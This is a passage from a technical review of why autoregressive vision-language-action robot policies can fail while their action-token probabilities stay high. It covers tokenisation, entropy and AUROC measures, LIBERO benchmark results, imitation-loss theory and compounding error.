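# Confident failures in autoregressive robot policies and their causes

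## How a robot policy generates actions and how its confidence is read

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, built on a vision-language model, that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. Autoregressive VLAs generate each movement as a sequence of discrete symbols, called action tokens, one at a time, as a language model generates words. The policy assigns each token a probability, but a high probability does not guarantee that the task is going well. In a confident failure, the probabilities stay high while the robot grasps the wrong object, moves as if it had received a different instruction, or drifts away from the task.

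In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a policy controlling a simulated robot arm the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", after replacing the dressing with alphabet soup. The arm reached out and grasped the soup. Suppose that the policy was autoregressive and gave every token of that reach a probability of about 0.95, just as it would have if the dressing had been there (the episode is real, but the probabilities are invented for illustration). A monitor that reads only token probabilities could not tell the two attempts apart, although a person watching would see the mistake at once.

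### From demonstrations to a movement

VLAs learn mostly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the robot's commands. Training then adjusts the policy to give high probability to the recorded command when it receives the corresponding image and instruction.

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the policy used in much of the work on token confidence, an open model with seven billion parameters trained on 970,000 real-robot demonstrations. The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded token. It is computed over action tokens only and has no term for whether the attempt succeeds. Training ran through the data 27 times, compared with one or two for a typical language model, because performance on the real robot kept improving until the policy predicted more than 95% of the training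 tokens correctly. After that much training, high token probabilities are normal in any scene close to the training data.

At each control step, OpenVLA receives the instruction and one camera image, 224 pixels square. Two vision encoders turn patches of the image into vectors, and a small network converts these into the format of word embeddings. The language model Llama 2 takes the converted vectors and the instruction and outputs seven tokens. Three encode the gripper's movement through space, three its rotation, and the last its opening or closing. Each token represents one of 256 bins. Llama 2 had only 100 spare entries in its vocabulary, so OpenVLA's developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens. In each dimension, the bins evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training commands, so that a few extreme commands don't make the bins wider.

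If this range runs from 2 cm back to 2 cm forward for forward movement, each bin is about 0.16 mm wide. A token near bin 128 leaves the gripper where it is, and bin 255 moves it about 2 cm forward. Software converts all seven bins back to distances and angles, and the arm moves.

The tokens come in order and each depends on those before it, so the probability of the whole command is a product:

$$p(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) = \prod_{d=1}^{7} p(a_{t,d} \mid o_t, \ell, a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,d-1})$$

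Here $o_t$ is the image at step $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t,d}$ is the token for dimension $d$. The software usually picks the most probable token each time. The camera then takes a new image and the computation repeats, about six times a second on a fast consumer graphics card.

Policies of this kind start over at each control step. Hu, Zaech and colleagues (2026), in *AR-VLA*, call the label "autoregressive" deceptive for them, because each token depends on earlier tokens within the same step and on nothing from earlier steps. A policy that has just closed its gripper on empty air keeps no record of the attempt and has only what the new image shows.

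Binning each dimension separately at every time step works badly for fast control. A two-armed robot that folds shirts receives 50 commands a second in 14 dimensions, so one second of movement takes 700 tokens, each close to the previous token for the same dimension. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) point out in *FAST* that a policy can then reach a low training loss by doing little more than copying the most recent token. The policy's confidence in a token can therefore be high merely because the motion is smooth.

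Their remedy is to compress a whole second of movement, called an action chunk, before turning it into tokens. The tokeniser rescales each dimension and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes a curve as a sum of slow and fast waves and is also used in JPEG images. It then scales and rounds the coefficients, so that most of the small ones become zero, and lists those for the slow waves first. Finally, byte-pair encoding merges frequent combinations into single tokens. This reduces the second of shirt-folding from 700 tokens to 53. The reduction is smaller for a single arm at five commands a second, from 35 tokens to 20. π0-FAST, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is the best-known policy that decodes such tokens.

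Compression changes what a token's probability describes. With OpenVLA, an analyst can look up the probability of the gripper token at a given moment. π0-FAST has no gripper token, because one token may encode parts of several action dimensions across the whole one-second chunk, and the number of tokens varies from chunk to chunk.

### Three numbers and a worked step

The simplest reading of confidence is the token probability $p$ itself, the share that the policy gave to the token it chose. The negative log-probability, $-\ln p$, carries the same information on a scale that starts at zero for certainty and rises as $p$ falls. Entropy takes in the whole distribution, including the bins the policy did not choose. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, compute it for each of OpenVLA's seven tokens as

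$$H_{t,d} = -\sum_{v} p_{t,d}(v)\,\ln p_{t,d}(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the 256 bins. With all the probability on one bin, entropy is 0. With equal probability on every bin it is $\ln 256$, or about 5.55.

If all seven tokens in a step have probability 0.95, the joint probability of the command is $0.95^7$, about 0.70, and the average negative log-probability is $-\ln 0.95$, about 0.05. The entropy depends on how the remaining 0.05 of each token's probability is distributed. It is about 0.20 per token if the remainder is all on one other bin, and about 0.48 if it is spread evenly over the other 255. In both cases the step counts as very certain.

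If the gripper token's probability falls to 0.50 while the others stay the same, the joint probability drops to 0.37, but the average token probability only falls from 0.95 to 0.89. When the uncertainty is about whether to close the gripper at this moment, that token may determine whether the attempt succeeds, but the average mostly hides its low probability.

Another weakness of entropy is that it doesn't depend on how far apart the bins are. A policy split evenly between two neighbouring bins has an entropy of 0.69, the same as one split evenly between hard left and hard right. In the example above, neighbouring bins differ by a sixth of a millimetre, while the difference between hard left and hard right could send the arm to a different object.

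A rollout (one recorded attempt, from start to success or the time limit) contains many steps, so researchers summarise the token probabilities rather than multiply them all together. A flawless 20-second run at six steps a second, with every token at 0.95, would have a joint probability of only about 2 in 10 billion billion. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the chosen tokens within a step and mostly use the value before the first movement. Tang and colleagues start with the entropy averaged over all steps and dimensions, then try the highest average within a short moving window. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, compares average and maximum versions of both probability and entropy. All of these are raw token scores, computed directly from the token probabilities with no training on which attempts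 succeeded.

Scores from different policies are not on the same scale. UniVLA, one of the policies that Zollo and Zemel test, chooses each of its four tokens from a codebook of 16, so its entropy can be at most 2.77, half the maximum for OpenVLA.

### What counts as a confident failure

A confident failure is a failed rollout whose raw token scores show no more uncertainty than those of successful rollouts of the same task. The rollouts must come from the same task because a delicate task may produce uncertain tokens even when the robot succeeds. The classification can also depend on which score is used, since a failure with one short burst of high entropy may look confident on the average but uncertain on the moving window.

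A robot's smooth motion doesn't show how confident its policy is. Software that always takes the most probable token can produce steady movement from a nearly flat distribution, as long as the same bin stays slightly more probable than the others. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and saw the robot go for the salad dressing "without any hesitation". This observation of the arm's movement doesn't establish how much probability the policy gave to the actions it chose.

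In a wrong-object failure, the robot grasps something other than the object named in the instruction. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish these failures from others, so *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) separately records whether the gripper holds the instructed object at the end, whether it held any object at any time, and whether it finished within 5 cm of the instructed object. A policy that nearly always picks up an object, but seldom the instructed one, has trouble selecting the target rather than grasping.

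In a disregarded-instruction failure, the robot does what it would have done under a different instruction or none at all. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the instruction asks for something feasible in a familiar scene, but the robot carries out the task it was trained to do there. The paper calls these counterfactual failures and attributes them to a vision shortcut, in which the policy chooses actions from the scene alone because the scene predicted the task during training. A single rollout can't establish that the robot disregarded the instruction, so someone has to run the same scene with a different instruction and see whether the movement changes.

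Drift is movement into states that the demonstrations did not cover, caused by the policy's own accumulated errors. It includes continuing after a missed grasp, when the gripper closes on nothing and the arm still proceeds to the basket. Zollo and Zemel note that token scores may not reveal the failure at that point, because the next action can be highly probable even when success is no longer possible. Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing altogether, and the arm still made its grasping motion at the usual spot. This resembles drift on video, but it isn't drift because the experimenters created the empty spot.

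The failure types overlap. The soup episode is a wrong-object failure by definition and quite possibly a disregarded instruction too. *APT* (2026) describes rollouts in which the policy grasps the correct object but then keeps pushing when it should place, which could count as either drift or a disregarded instruction. *APT* divides failures into language-following errors (wrong subtask, wrong moment to switch, wrong target) and errors of physical execution, and these categories do not map one-to-one onto the three types used here.

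### Measuring whether a score separates failures from successes

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Five rollouts are enough to compute one. Let the risk score be average entropy, with two failures at 0.40 and 0.15 and three successes at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. That makes six pairs of a failure and a success. The failure at 0.40 outranks all three successes. The failure at 0.15 outranks only the success at 0.10. Four pairs out of six are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. (A tie would count as half.)

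A score of 1 means the measure perfectly separates failures from successes, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, failures tend to look more certain than successes. Tang and colleagues find that OpenVLA's average entropy scores about 0.5 on long tasks.

In the example, a threshold of 0.35 catches one failure without a false alarm, but the other failure scores in the same range as the successes, so the score can't effectively separate it from them. The AUROC combines both failures into one middling value, so it doesn't give the share of failures that are confident, and two policies with the same AUROC may differ greatly in that share. Pooling tasks can also make the AUROC misleadingly high. If hard tasks have both higher entropy and more failures, the pooled AUROC rises even when the score can't tell a good attempt from a bad one within any single task.

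### LIBERO and its altered versions

Most of the recordings come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles household objects and the simulator labels each attempt as a success or failure. Researchers mainly use four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the layout of the objects ("Pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin…"), Object varies the item to fetch, and Goal varies what to do in one fixed scene, such as opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. The fourth suite, called LIBERO-10 or LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks, such as putting both the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket. Zollo and Zemel run 50 randomised starts per task, or 500 rollouts per suite.

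According to Zhou and colleagues, each task in the standard test has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task, and only the starting positions shift slightly. So a policy that has memorised the movements can score well.

LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark, deliberately breaks that match by changing the look or size of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. Policies with success rates above 90% on the original benchmark fell to zero under some of these changes. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses four of the five kinds of change, with 200 attempts for each combination of suite and change.

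*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Across the ten policies tested, changes to the camera viewpoint and starting pose reduced success the most, in some cases from 95% to below 30%. Another of the paper's tests comes closer than the soup episode to a pure wrong-object failure. It changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, and the policies tended to go for the soup anyway. Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus as a whole. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8% on it, against 98.2% on the original LIBERO, and π0.5, a later policy in the π0 family, scores 2.1 points lower than ΔWAM on LIBERO-Plus.

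### Policies with and without token probabilities

Many prominent policies generate actions without decoding tokens. A flow-based policy such as π0 starts from random noise and shifts it in a few small steps along a learned direction until it becomes a continuous action chunk. This can be faster than decoding tokens. Pertsch and colleagues report that π0 generates a second of movement in ten steps and about 100 milliseconds, while π0-FAST decodes 30 to 60 tokens and takes about 750 milliseconds. Regression policies are simpler still. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) turns OpenVLA into OpenVLA-OFT by replacing the layer that outputs tokens with a small network that outputs the action directly.

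| Policy | Output | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | seven binned tokens per step | yes |
| MolmoAct | several binned tokens per dimension | yes |
| UniVLA | four tokens from a learned codebook of 16 | yes |
| NORA, π0-FAST | compressed tokens for an action chunk | yes |
| FASTerVLA | learned tokens, decoded block by block | yes |
| OpenVLA-OFT | continuous action by regression | no |
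| π0, π0.5, OpenEAI-VLA | continuous action by flow matching | no |

Research on both token-based and flow-matching policies was active in 2026. On the token side, *FASTer* (2025) introduced FASTerVLA, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) uses FAST tokens, and *ActionPiece* (2026) proposes another tokeniser and lists several recent alternatives. *OpenAI-Platform* (2026) surveys the options and then uses flow matching to build a new open policy.

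A flow model defines a probability density in principle, but ordinary use does not compute it for the chosen action. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) leaves π0 out of its probability-based tests because π0's action probabilities are not directly interpretable, and *SAFE* marks token scores as not applicable to π0. A regression policy does not produce a probability distribution over actions.

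Fang and colleagues ran some of the best behavioural experiments, but the three policies they tested, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, don't produce token probabilities. Their results can establish that a robot carried out the wrong task, but not whether an autoregressive policy would have given that task high probability. Their failure rates may not apply to autoregressive policies either. When Pertsch and colleagues trained the flow-based π0 and the autoregressive π0-FAST on the same large collection of tabletop recordings, π0 often ignored the instruction and π0-FAST followed it more closely. They left this difference for later work to explain.

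## What training on demonstrations makes a token probability mean

An autoregressive VLA is trained with a cross-entropy loss on demonstrations, which pushes a token's probability towards the share of demonstrators who issued the corresponding command when given the same image and instruction. That share can differ greatly from how often the command leads to success.

### What cross-entropy rewards

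Let $D$ be the recorded demonstrations, with image $o$, instruction $\ell$ and command $a$ as before. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make this average as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\left[\ln p_\theta(a \mid o,\ell)\right]$$

Take one image and one instruction, and let $q(a)$ be the share of demonstrations in which the person steering the robot gave command $a$ at that point. The average loss there splits into two parts:

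$$-\sum_a q(a)\ln p_\theta(a) \;=\; H(q) \;+\; \sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

The first part, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which doesn't depend on the policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the demonstrators'. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when $p_\theta = q$. *ActionCodec* (2026), a paper on the design of action tokens, uses the same identity to separate "target entropy from model-fitting error". Since the probability of a command is the product of its token probabilities, the result also holds for each token, given the tokens before it.

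Suppose 70 of 100 demonstrators steer round a bowl on the left and 30 on the right. A policy that gives the left turn a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 at 0.5, so training pushes the probability towards 0.7. This would be true even if every right turn knocked over a glass a few seconds later.

Real training only approximates this. Two camera images are almost never identical, so the policy has to use similar images to estimate how often demonstrators chose each token. Many passes through the data can also push the recorded token's probability towards 1 on the training images. The resulting probabilities may be much too concentrated on one token, but they still estimate what a demonstrator would do.

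The training loss does not depend on whether a demonstration succeeded. If we labelled each recording a success or a failure and then shuffled the labels, the loss and the trained policy would stay the same. Outcomes can affect training only through the choice of recordings. *OpenVLA* reports that its developers replayed all the LIBERO demonstrations in the simulator before adapting the model and deleted those that failed, including 121 of the 500 for the long tasks. This keeps bad examples out of training, but it also leaves no data showing how a failed attempt differs from a successful one.

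Keeping failed demonstrations in the training data doesn't help either if the loss treats them like successful ones. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had one operator record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions: one in which the simulated arm put a can into the correct bin, and one in which it tossed the can outside. An imitation policy with a memory of recent steps reached 70% success when trained on this data, compared with 99% when trained on 100 demonstrations by two experienced operators. The gap isn't purely the effect of the tossed cans, because the operators also differ, but a policy that copies both kinds of recording should sometimes toss the can.

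### Fit to the demonstrations and progress on the task

Imitation fit is how probable an action is under the behaviour learned from demonstrations. Task progress is the probability that the attempt will succeed from the present point, which reinforcement learning calls the value:

$$V^{\pi}(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \pi)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy that will choose the remaining actions. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that this function is also the best predictor of success under a standard scoring rule. The value depends on factors that do not appear in the imitation loss, such as whether the object will slip, whether this particular policy can recover from a missed grasp, and which object the instruction named.

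A policy can be very uncertain during an attempt that is bound to succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give a nearly minimal example, a task with two steps and the same two actions available at each. At the first step, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, while neither action earns a reward at the second step. An attempt succeeds if the total reward reaches 1. Expert demonstrators always take the rewarded action first and then choose at random, because the second choice doesn't affect success.

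A policy that copies these experts perfectly gives its first action a probability of 1 and its second a probability of 0.5. The entropy rises from 0 to 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options, only because the experts are indifferent between the two second actions. Every attempt still succeeds, so the value after the first action is 1.

Their robot example of this is a gripper moving through the air with nothing in it. It doesn't matter then whether the fingers are open or closed. If the demonstrators opened and closed them at random, a policy that imitates the demonstrators accurately will split its probability between the "open" and "closed" tokens, even when the attempt is going well.

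Measurements also show that a policy can fit its demonstrations poorly and still succeed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, trained autoregressive policies on LIBERO's Spatial suite, with 14 tokens for each chunk of 16 movements and 256 possible values per token. One policy completed a training task in 45 of 50 attempts, although its loss on that task averaged 3.42 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the demonstrator's token. The policy's own first choices will have been more probable, but 3% is still far below the 95% token accuracy of OpenVLA's training run. Many of the 256 values presumably produce almost the same movement.

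A monitor could partly address this by ignoring steps that don't matter, but this wouldn't help when the policy is confident and wrong at an important step.

### The red cup and the blue cup

In a constructed example, a red cup stands on the left of a table and a blue cup on the right. People record 100 demonstrations in this scene. In 98 of them the instruction is to pick up the red cup, and the arm goes left. In the other 2 the instruction is to pick up the blue cup, and the arm goes right. Assume that the first token of an attempt determines whether the arm goes left or right.

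A policy that uses the instruction can give the correct direction a probability of 1 every time, for a loss of zero on that token. A policy whose output doesn't depend on the words can do no better than the overall shares, 0.98 for left and 0.02 for right. Its average loss is

$$-0.98\ln 0.98 - 0.02\ln 0.02 \approx 0.098$$

This 0.098 is the most that using the instruction can reduce the loss on that token, and it equals the mutual information between instruction and action, given the image. With 50 demonstrations of each cup, the reduction would be 0.69, seven times as much. With 100 demonstrations of the red cup and none of the blue, it would be zero, and the loss would not distinguish a policy that uses the instruction from one that doesn't. The reduction is also limited to the start of the attempt, because once the arm is visibly moving toward one of the cups, the image alone is enough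 to predict the direction. A policy that always goes left would still appear highly accurate in training, because it predicts 98% of these first tokens correctly.

So the assumption that a policy might end up ignoring the words is not far-fetched. Fang and colleagues trace vision shortcuts to just this imbalance: people record demonstrations of only a few of the tasks that a scene allows. (The policies they tested kept part of their success, in some cases most of it, with no instruction at all.)

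Suppose training has produced the policy that doesn't use the words. When someone asks for the red cup, the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.98, and the arm picks up the red cup. When someone then asks for the blue cup, the policy gives "left" the same probability, and the arm picks up the red cup again. The value is close to 1 in the first attempt and 0 from the start of the second.

In the second attempt, the policy fits the demonstrations poorly, because no demonstrator who heard "blue cup" went left. But the poor fit affects only 2% of the recordings and adds little to the average loss. The uncertain success in the two-step example, by contrast, would occur even if the policy copied its experts exactly.

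### When no token score can separate success from failure

The argument doesn't depend on the numbers. Take any policy for which

$$p(a \mid o, \ell) = p(a \mid o)$$

for every image and every instruction. Start two attempts from the same position, one with each instruction, and let the software take the most probable token each time. The first images are identical, so the token probabilities are identical, and so is the first command. The arm moves in the same way, the second images are identical, and so on until the end. The two attempts have the same tokens with the same probabilities, although one succeeds and the other fails.

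Average entropy is therefore the same for both attempts. So are the lowest token probability, the highest average in a moving window, and the output of a neural network trained on thousands of labelled rollouts that receives only token probabilities. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues call this kind of network a black box success predictor. Training it on outcomes helps in many situations, but not here, because its inputs are the same in both attempts.

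Suppose a tester runs both instructions from the same 50 starting positions, and all the red-cup attempts succeed while all the blue-cup attempts fail. Each failure then has exactly the same score as the success from the same starting position, so the AUROC is 0.5 whichever score the tester picks.

If the software samples its tokens at random, or the physics varies a little from run to run, the two attempts will no longer be identical. They will still come from the same distribution, so a token score will be no better than guessing on average. The result does depend on the matched starting positions. If requests for the blue cup mostly came in badly lit scenes, a token score might reflect the lighting and seem to detect the failures.

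Partial use of the words can break the result completely. Fang and colleagues write the action distribution as a product of a preference that comes from the scene and a term for the instruction:

$$P(a \mid o,\ell) \propto P(a \mid o)\cdot P(\ell \mid a,o)$$

In the cup scene, the first factor favours the red cup by 49 to 1. Suppose that naming the blue cup shifts the odds towards it by 10 to 1. The arm still goes left and picks up the wrong cup, but the probability of "left" falls to 0.83 and the entropy is 0.46. A request for the red cup, with the same 10 to 1 in its favour, gives "left" a probability of 0.998 and an entropy of about 0.015. An entropy threshold would now catch the error with the blue cup, and by the definition used here it would no longer be a confident failure.

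The other solution is to give the monitor more information than the tokens. A monitor that also reads the instruction could learn from past outcomes that requests for the blue cup fail in this scene, or it could check the colour of the cup in the gripper. The instruction might also be readable from the policy's internal state, even if it has no effect on the output. Rerunning the scene with a different instruction would show whether the instruction affects the output, but that alone doesn't predict failure, because a policy that ignores the instruction still succeeds when asked for the red cup.

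### Imitation loss beside success rates

If the loss measures fit and not progress, a policy with a lower loss need not succeed more often. Several groups have tested this by comparing loss with success. Their results can't show whether the token probabilities of a single rollout reveal its failure, because the groups mostly compared whole policies or checkpoints saved during training, and most of the policies produce continuous actions.

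Validation loss and success rate can diverge, and roboticists knew this before VLAs existed. Mandlekar and colleagues saved checkpoints at regular intervals and tested each in 50 simulated rollouts. For a task that involved picking up a square nut and placing it on a rod, they held back 30% of the demonstrations to measure validation loss. The best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts, while the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. In a harder task, where two arms hand over a hammer, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. Validation loss reached its lowest point early and then rose, while the success rate also kept rising.

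Part of the reason may be how the robot used the output. These policies predict a mixture of bell curves over possible actions, and the loss depends on the curves' width. In the rollouts, the experimenters set the width to almost zero, so that only the centres counted. A policy that becomes overconfident therefore gets a worse validation loss but may move the arm just as well, or better. Similarly, when the software takes the most probable token from an autoregressive VLA, the movement depends only on which token ranks first, while the loss depends on how much probability the recorded token gets.

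OpenVLA's training accuracy of over 95% can be compared only loosely with its success rates. *OpenVLA* reports 85.0% success over 60 rollouts on one real robot. Versions adapted to LIBERO averaged 76.5% across the four suites and 53.7% on the long tasks. The accuracy is for single tokens in the training data, many of the real-robot tasks involved new objects or backgrounds, and the paper gives no token accuracy for the LIBERO versions. Within the training run, accuracy and real-robot performance rose together.

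Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, made a more careful comparison, using 930 rollouts on a cheap real arm that had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy, none autoregressive, on 12 to 200 demonstrations. A policy trained on only 12 fitted them almost perfectly but mostly failed at the task. ACT, which predicts a chunk of movements by regression, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. Across ACT's checkpoints, higher loss on the training demonstrations went with more success. So high confidence on familiar images may show only that the dataset was small enough to memorise.

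#### Arms that never start

The most common failure in Cowling's study was an arm that never left its resting position. Exact imitation can produce this kind of confident failure. Suppose that in every demonstration the arm rests for ten images that look the same, and the recorded command is "hold still" for the first nine and "move" for the tenth. A policy that imitates the demonstrations exactly gives "hold still" a probability of 0.9. The software takes the most probable command, so the arm doesn't move and the image doesn't change. The policy then gives "hold still" a probability of 0.9 again, and this repeats until time runs out, even though every demonstration succeeded.

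In BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot recordings, every demonstration began with a command of all zeros. *OpenVLA* reports that a policy trained on the unedited data often output zeros and froze on a real robot, and that deleting the first step of each demonstration mostly fixed this. RT-2-X, a closed VLA with 55 billion parameters, had the same problem but couldn't be retrained, so the robot carried out its second most probable action throughout. According to the paper, this made RT-2-X much more successful. The most probable action was often one that made no progress, but the paper doesn't give the probabilities, so it's unclear how confident the policies were when they froze.

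In Cowling's study, one version of Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by removing noise step by step, had the lowest error on held-out demonstrations of any policy but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts, the arm never started. The error covers fewer future steps for Diffusion Policy than for the others, which makes it look better by comparison. Error on held-out demonstrations can't reveal a failure to start, because the person always moved eventually, and holding still even lowers a policy's error on the idle first images. Cutting the idle start out of the training data raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Dim lighting on the test bench also contributed, since the same checkpoints started more often in brighter light.

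#### The same accuracy at a different speed

An experiment on memory use in *OpenVLA* also separates fit from progress. Storing the policy's weights at a lower precision of 8 bits each left token accuracy on the training data about the same, but success over 80 real-robot rollouts fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. The 8-bit version produced 1.2 commands a second, while the robot's controller was meant to receive five, as in the demonstrations. When the robot instead finished each movement before the policy computed the next, the 8-bit version succeeded 74.4% of the time and the full-precision version 70.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The earlier drop in success therefore came from the policy's slowness rather than from worse predictions.

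#### Where loss and success agree

Imitation error can still help predict success. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 27 versions of VLAs on a benchmark of 49 simulated tasks. The rank correlation between success and the error of the continuous actions on held-out demonstrations was −0.61, where −1 would mean that a lower error always goes with more success. When they counted only the short stretches where accuracy decides the outcome, such as a grasp or an insertion, and allowed for small differences in timing, the correlation strengthened to −0.87.

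That fits the two-step example, since much of the average over a whole demonstration comes from stretches where several different movements would work. The agreement between error and success also depends on how the policies differ. The plain error ranked five checkpoints of one training run perfectly by success. But when the policies differed in training set size, higher plain error went with higher success, with a correlation of +0.90 across five sizes, while the restricted error had a correlation of −0.70.

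Cowling found a similar pattern after excluding rollouts in which the arm never moved. For SmolVLA, a small flow-based policy, the correlation between held-out error and success in the remaining rollouts was −0.81. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors and, once the arm was moving, nearly equal success rates of 71% and 73%. When the rollouts without movement were included, the rates were 38% and 73%. So imitation error can be quite informative when the robot does roughly what the demonstrations show, but it doesn't help with failures that are absent from the demonstrations.

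Two comparisons of VLA training losses are less conclusive. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six flow-type VLAs, built on different vision-language models, on the same data. Two of them finished with almost the same training loss and succeeded in 85.5% and 83.8% of 10,000 simulated rollouts each. But each was trained only once, and random variation between training runs can exceed that 1.7-point difference. In the study by Yang and colleagues, which used a different benchmark, the three training runs of one recipe had success rates ranging from 81.6% to 90.7%.

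Yang and colleagues do test an autoregressive policy, but their evidence that lower loss accompanies higher success is mixed. They compared two methods for turning movements into tokens. The one with the lower loss per token (3.42 against 3.51) also had the higher average success (86.2% against 83.2%), but the order reversed in one of the three pairs of training runs. They report the loss for only one task in one run, where the policy with the higher loss did slightly better, succeeding in 48 of 50 attempts against 45.

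#### Putting the outcome into the loss

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tries the remedy that the derivation suggests by training OpenVLA's token probabilities on outcomes. The method pairs images from a successful and a failed rollout of the same task, taken at about the same fraction of the way through. It then adjusts a small set of added weights until the average probability of the top tokens is at least 0.2 higher for the success. After this training, a token probability is no longer an estimate of what a demonstrator would do.

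After the extra training, the AUROC of a score based on the least certain token rose from 0.45 to 0.73 on 100 held-out starting positions from LIBERO's long tasks. By this score, the policy had previously been slightly more certain when it failed than when it succeeded. The change may be partly due to the adjusted policy moving differently and so seeing different images, rather than scoring the same situations differently. Its success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs, a difference too small to establish that the new loss made the robot worse at the task.

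## Why small errors grow while confidence stays high

The policy that always reaches for the red cup goes wrong with its first movement. A policy can also start well and fail through drift, in which each error makes the next more likely. Theorists have worked out how fast such errors can grow, under assumptions that vary widely between papers. Their theorems don't cover the policy's confidence, so we need a separate explanation for why it stays high during drift.

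### How one wrong action can ruin the rest of an attempt

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of imperfect imitation can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator $\pi^*$, in the states that the demonstrator visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

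$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With $T = 200$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the policy can take up to four extra bad steps per attempt on average.

In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step. Because $\epsilon$ is an average over all 200 steps, the policy then errs on that step in 2% of attempts. If that error ruins every later step, those attempts lose all 200 steps and the rest lose none, an average of 4 lost steps per attempt. If the errors were spread evenly over the attempt, the average loss would be about half as large, because a late error leaves fewer steps to ruin.

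In both cases about 2% of attempts go wrong. If attempts are scored only on whether they succeed, as in LIBERO, the failure rate can rise by at most $T\epsilon$, which is 0.02. The square comes from counting every bad step after the error.

The bound is lower if $\epsilon$ is measured on the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, the example gives 0.02 bad steps instead of 4. Their training method, DAgger, aims for low error on these states. It runs the current policy, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each state reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. A policy trained only on a fixed set of recordings never gets these corrections. If a wrong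 movement knocks a glass off the table, the demonstrator can't recover either, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

An error rate of 0.0001 is also optimistic. If 5% of commands were wrong, close to OpenVLA's error rate on its training tokens, the quadratic bound would be 2,000. The maximum for an attempt is 200, so the bound would be uninformative. It also counts a token one bin off, a sixth of a millimetre in the earlier example, the same as a movement in the opposite direction.

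### Slower and faster growth under other assumptions

The cross-entropy loss that trains action tokens can avoid the quadratic growth, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove. The older argument starts from an error rate per step and adds up the consequences. Theirs starts from the number of demonstrations, $n$. Adding the log-losses of all the steps in a demonstration gives the log-loss of the demonstration as a whole, apart from terms that the policy can't affect. Training therefore fits the distribution of entire attempts, and this limits the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere along the way. If $\Pi$ is a finite set of candidate policies and $J$ now stands for reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

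$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward an attempt can earn. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the length of the task doesn't appear at all. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss of reward grows in proportion to $T$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse relative to their experts.

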